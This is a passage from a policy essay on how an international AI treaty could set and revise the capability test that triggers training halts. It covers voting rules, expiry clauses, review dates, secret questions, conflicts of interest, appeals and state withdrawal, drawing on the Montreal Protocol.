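The parties can also use linked scores to define loosening. A revision counts as a loosening if any panel system that met the old test misses the new one, even if other systems newly meet it. Moving the threshold from 62 on the older Artificial Analysis index to 51 on the newer one would count, because Claude Fable 5 meets the first but not the second. If a treaty makes loosening harder without defining it this way, every government has a reason to describe its proposal as a tightening.

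Suppose a treaty has 60 parties, of which 20 have large AI industries ("AI states"), including the United States and China, and 40 do not. One proposal would lower the threshold from 90 to 85. Eight AI states, including China but not the United States, and 36 of the other parties support it. A rival proposal would raise the threshold to 95. Fourteen AI states, including both the United States and China, and 22 of the other parties support that one.

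| Rule | Tightening to 85, with 44 votes | Loosening to 95, with 36 votes | Fewest states that can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (31 votes) | Passes | Passes | 30 |
| Two-thirds (40 votes) | Passes | Fails | 21 |
| A majority of each group (11 and 21 votes) | Fails | Passes | 10 AI states |
| The United States and China must both agree | Fails | Passes | 1 |

When a vote fails, the old threshold stays. This favours continued training if the proposal was to tighten the threshold, and an earlier halt if it was to loosen it, so a demanding voting rule is not cautious in itself. In this example, the two-state veto used in the paper by Scher and colleagues would keep a lax test against the wishes of 44 states, then let two governments relax it further. Requiring a majority of each group would have the same result, because AI states can block the tightening and majorities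 of both groups favour the loosening. Montreal's rule also requires two-thirds of all votes, so both proposals would fail and the threshold would stay at 90. With different votes, either rule would protect the states without AI industries.

A rule that required a simple majority to tighten the test, but two-thirds of all parties and a majority of each group to loosen it, would let the first proposal pass and block the second. The parties to the Montreal Protocol use the same voting rule in both directions, but they have written a review clause that covered only tightening. The amendment published by UNEP required them to examine in 1992 whether they could phase out methyl chloroform, a solvent, faster than by 2005, and did not mention a slower schedule. That year they moved the date up to 1996 for developed countries.

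Even so, 31 states without AI industries could set the threshold at 60 and halt training runs that endangered nobody, and 21 states could then prevent a return to 90. This objection is correct, because making the threshold easier to tighten than to loosen deliberately makes a mistaken halt more likely in order to make a missed danger less likely. That is worthwhile only if a missed danger would do much more harm than a mistaken halt, and a government that considers an AI takeover almost impossible has no reason to accept it.

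An expiry date can limit the damage. A tightening that passed by a simple majority could lapse after six months unless two-thirds of the parties confirmed it. The proposal with 44 votes would survive, but one with 35 would lapse. This weakens the original protection, because 21 states that wanted to resume training could withhold confirmation and wait for the tightening to expire. The parties could also let the institute correct a proven marking error without a vote, even when the correction ended a halt, provided that reviewers had checked the questions without knowing which ones the system had passed.

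Keeping the old test makes little sense when everyone agrees it is broken. But if the committee withdraws it and then deadlocks over a replacement, no test can trigger a halt and training continues. The 30-day rule in the MIRI drafts has a similar weakness, because deadlock restores the old limit. The treaty could instead name a reserve battery of tests, or a temporary cap on the size of training runs, that would apply until the committee agreed on a replacement.

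A temporary cap works best if neither side likes it, because both then have a reason to agree on a replacement. If the cap is very low, states that want a halt will refuse every replacement, and if it is very high, states with large developers will. Negotiators could ask both groups in advance which cap they would least like to live with, although the answers would change as each state's companies advanced or fell behind.

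### When the committee may act

Fixed review dates prevent the committee from ignoring the test for years or revising it just before an unwelcome result. The committee might meet every March and September, with no new version taking effect during an evaluation. Outside those months, it could correct marking errors or tighten the test in an emergency, but not loosen it.

Artificial Analysis tried something similar and found it hard to sustain. On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI began to release Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep its index stable through recent model launches. In the same post, it announced version 4.2 because frontier models were improving so quickly. Version 4.3 followed within days. The firm had good reasons, including that leading systems had nearly reached the maximum score on one of its science tests. But if a treaty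 body had changed its test twice in the week after a record-breaking launch, the developer's government would have accused it of reacting to the model.

A review date also achieves little if missing it has no consequences, as with the whaling commission's 1990 deadline. In the ozone amendment, the parties promised to review the position of developing countries by 1995 and adopt any revisions they thought necessary, but they could decide that none were. An AI treaty could make each battery expire a few months after its review date, with the reserve battery taking over unless the parties had renewed or replaced the old one.

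### Secret questions

The institute would have to keep its questions secret, because developers could otherwise train on them. To make its index harder to game, Artificial Analysis doubled the share that depends on private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, and raised it to 45% in version 4.3. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The faults in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath emerged only after someone reread the tasks.

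*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the results on every question. Unlike an overall score, these results would let statisticians see whether each question separates stronger systems from weaker ones, and whether the answers depend on formatting or leaks instead of the intended ability.

The institute could allow some outside scrutiny while keeping the test secret. It could number the questions and publish which systems answered each one correctly, but not the text. Auditors chosen by rival governments could read the full questions in a secure room. The institute could also release questions once it stopped using them. In the invented case, 150 questions from version 1 would become public on 1 June, so anyone could check most of the March verdict. The 50 shared questions would have to stay secret because they link the versions,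 and each reuse would increase the risk of a leak.

This does not fully answer the objection, because the company and the public would have to trust the auditors for the first three months of the halt, when the company would most want to challenge the result. Publishing the whole battery in March would let developers prepare for the next test, so some loss of scrutiny is unavoidable.

### Experts with ties

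Few people can both judge frontier systems and show that they have no connection to the companies that build them. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results sampled came from METR's time-horizon programme, which gives an idea of how small the field is. The sample does not cover every result, and the concentration does not itself amount to a conflict of interest. But results from one programme can share the same mistakes, so a treaty body that relied on these 52 would have much less independent evidence than the number suggests.

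Friendly relations can also look like partiality. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls Astra the best model the foundation has ever tested. The praise evidently did not stop the foundation from publishing Astra's much lower score in the Standard harness. Still, a treaty should bar its certifiers from appearing in a developer's publicity.

A treaty that excluded everyone with any tie to the industry might have too few competent people left. But if it required only disclosure, as the UN's AI panel does, an expert with shares in a company could help decide whether that company had to stop. Aguilera Briones suggests recording interests by type: financial, contractual, regulatory, organisational, professional and intellectual. The types deserve different weight, and he warns against treating a difference of scientific opinion as a conflict of interest.

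A treaty using those categories could bar anyone who owns shares in a developer, or was paid by one in the past two years, from voting on certifications and revisions. They could still give evidence. A researcher who had argued for years that AGI was near could vote after disclosing that intellectual commitment. A member who hopes to work for a developer next year has nothing to disclose yet, so the treaty would also need a waiting period before former members could take such jobs.

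These rules cannot produce a neutral committee. Aguilera Briones concedes that every author of an AGI definition may have some interest in the verdict. The parties can at least choose members whose interests conflict, and have two institutes test each system separately. A company with allies on the committee would still have to explain a bad result from both institutes.

### Reasons, dissents and appeals

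The committee should publish an explanation of each revision. The explanation would identify the flaw, show how the change served the treaty's purpose, list the old and new results for every panel system, and record the votes, the members' interests and any dissents. A government that wanted a test changed to benefit its own company would then need a justification that experts were willing to sign.

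Disclosure can be useful even when it exposes a weakness. In its January revision, METR disclosed that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest, so readers can judge how far to trust the longest horizons. Published dissents have a similar use. If four members wrote that the new memory questions rewarded a particular product design, the next review could begin with those questions.

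A committee can still agree on the result first and write the reasons afterwards. WHO's emergency committees published statements for years without saying clearly which criteria an outbreak had met. Developers may also insist that the key evidence is confidential. A fixed form requiring an answer under each heading would make omissions easier to see, but someone outside the committee must be able to act on them.

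A small appeal panel of judges and statisticians could cancel a revision that fell outside the purpose clause, broke the rules on timing or conflicts of interest, or contained an arithmetical mistake. The panel should not decide whether another test would have been wiser, because it would then be a second revision committee. The developer should be able to appeal against a certification that its system meets the trigger, and any party should be able to appeal against a finding that a system does not. If only the developer could appeal, every successful appeal would allow more training.

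The treaty must also specify what happens during an appeal. Under the 1990 ozone amendment, a developing country could report that it was unable to comply because it had not received enough promised money or technology. The other parties could not start non-compliance proceedings until they met to decide what to do. A few more months of CFC use did limited harm, but an AI company with the same protection could finish its next training run before the judges ruled. The halt should therefore continue during the appeal, and the judges should have a deadline of perhaps 60 days.

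A government could still block the appeal by refusing to approve new judges, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. To prevent this, the parties could agree on a long list of judges at the start and fill vacancies by lot. If the panel still missed its deadline, the halt would continue, which would be unfair to a company with a good case. The parties could promise to compensate companies that eventually won, though the sums might be enormous.

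### When a powerful state leaves

None of these rules binds a government outside the treaty. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. The treaty could, for example, keep the halt in force for any state whose company had built a certified system before its government gave notice, but the remaining parties would then have to enforce that clause against a former member. The sanctions, chip controls and disruption of dangerous projects that Scher and colleagues propose might work against a small country, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war.

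The safeguards can give a government with a genuine complaint less reason to leave the treaty. The MIRI paper requires 12 months' notice to leave. If a state can get an appeal decided in 60 days and a vote on lifting the halt within six months, it can correct a mistaken halt sooner by staying. A rule that made loosening almost impossible would remove that advantage.

A fast appeal won't stop a government from leaving the treaty if it loses and still wants to train AI systems. Before the vote, such a government may also threaten to leave, and the other parties may loosen the test to keep it in. They could do this while following every rule on notice, majorities and published reasons.
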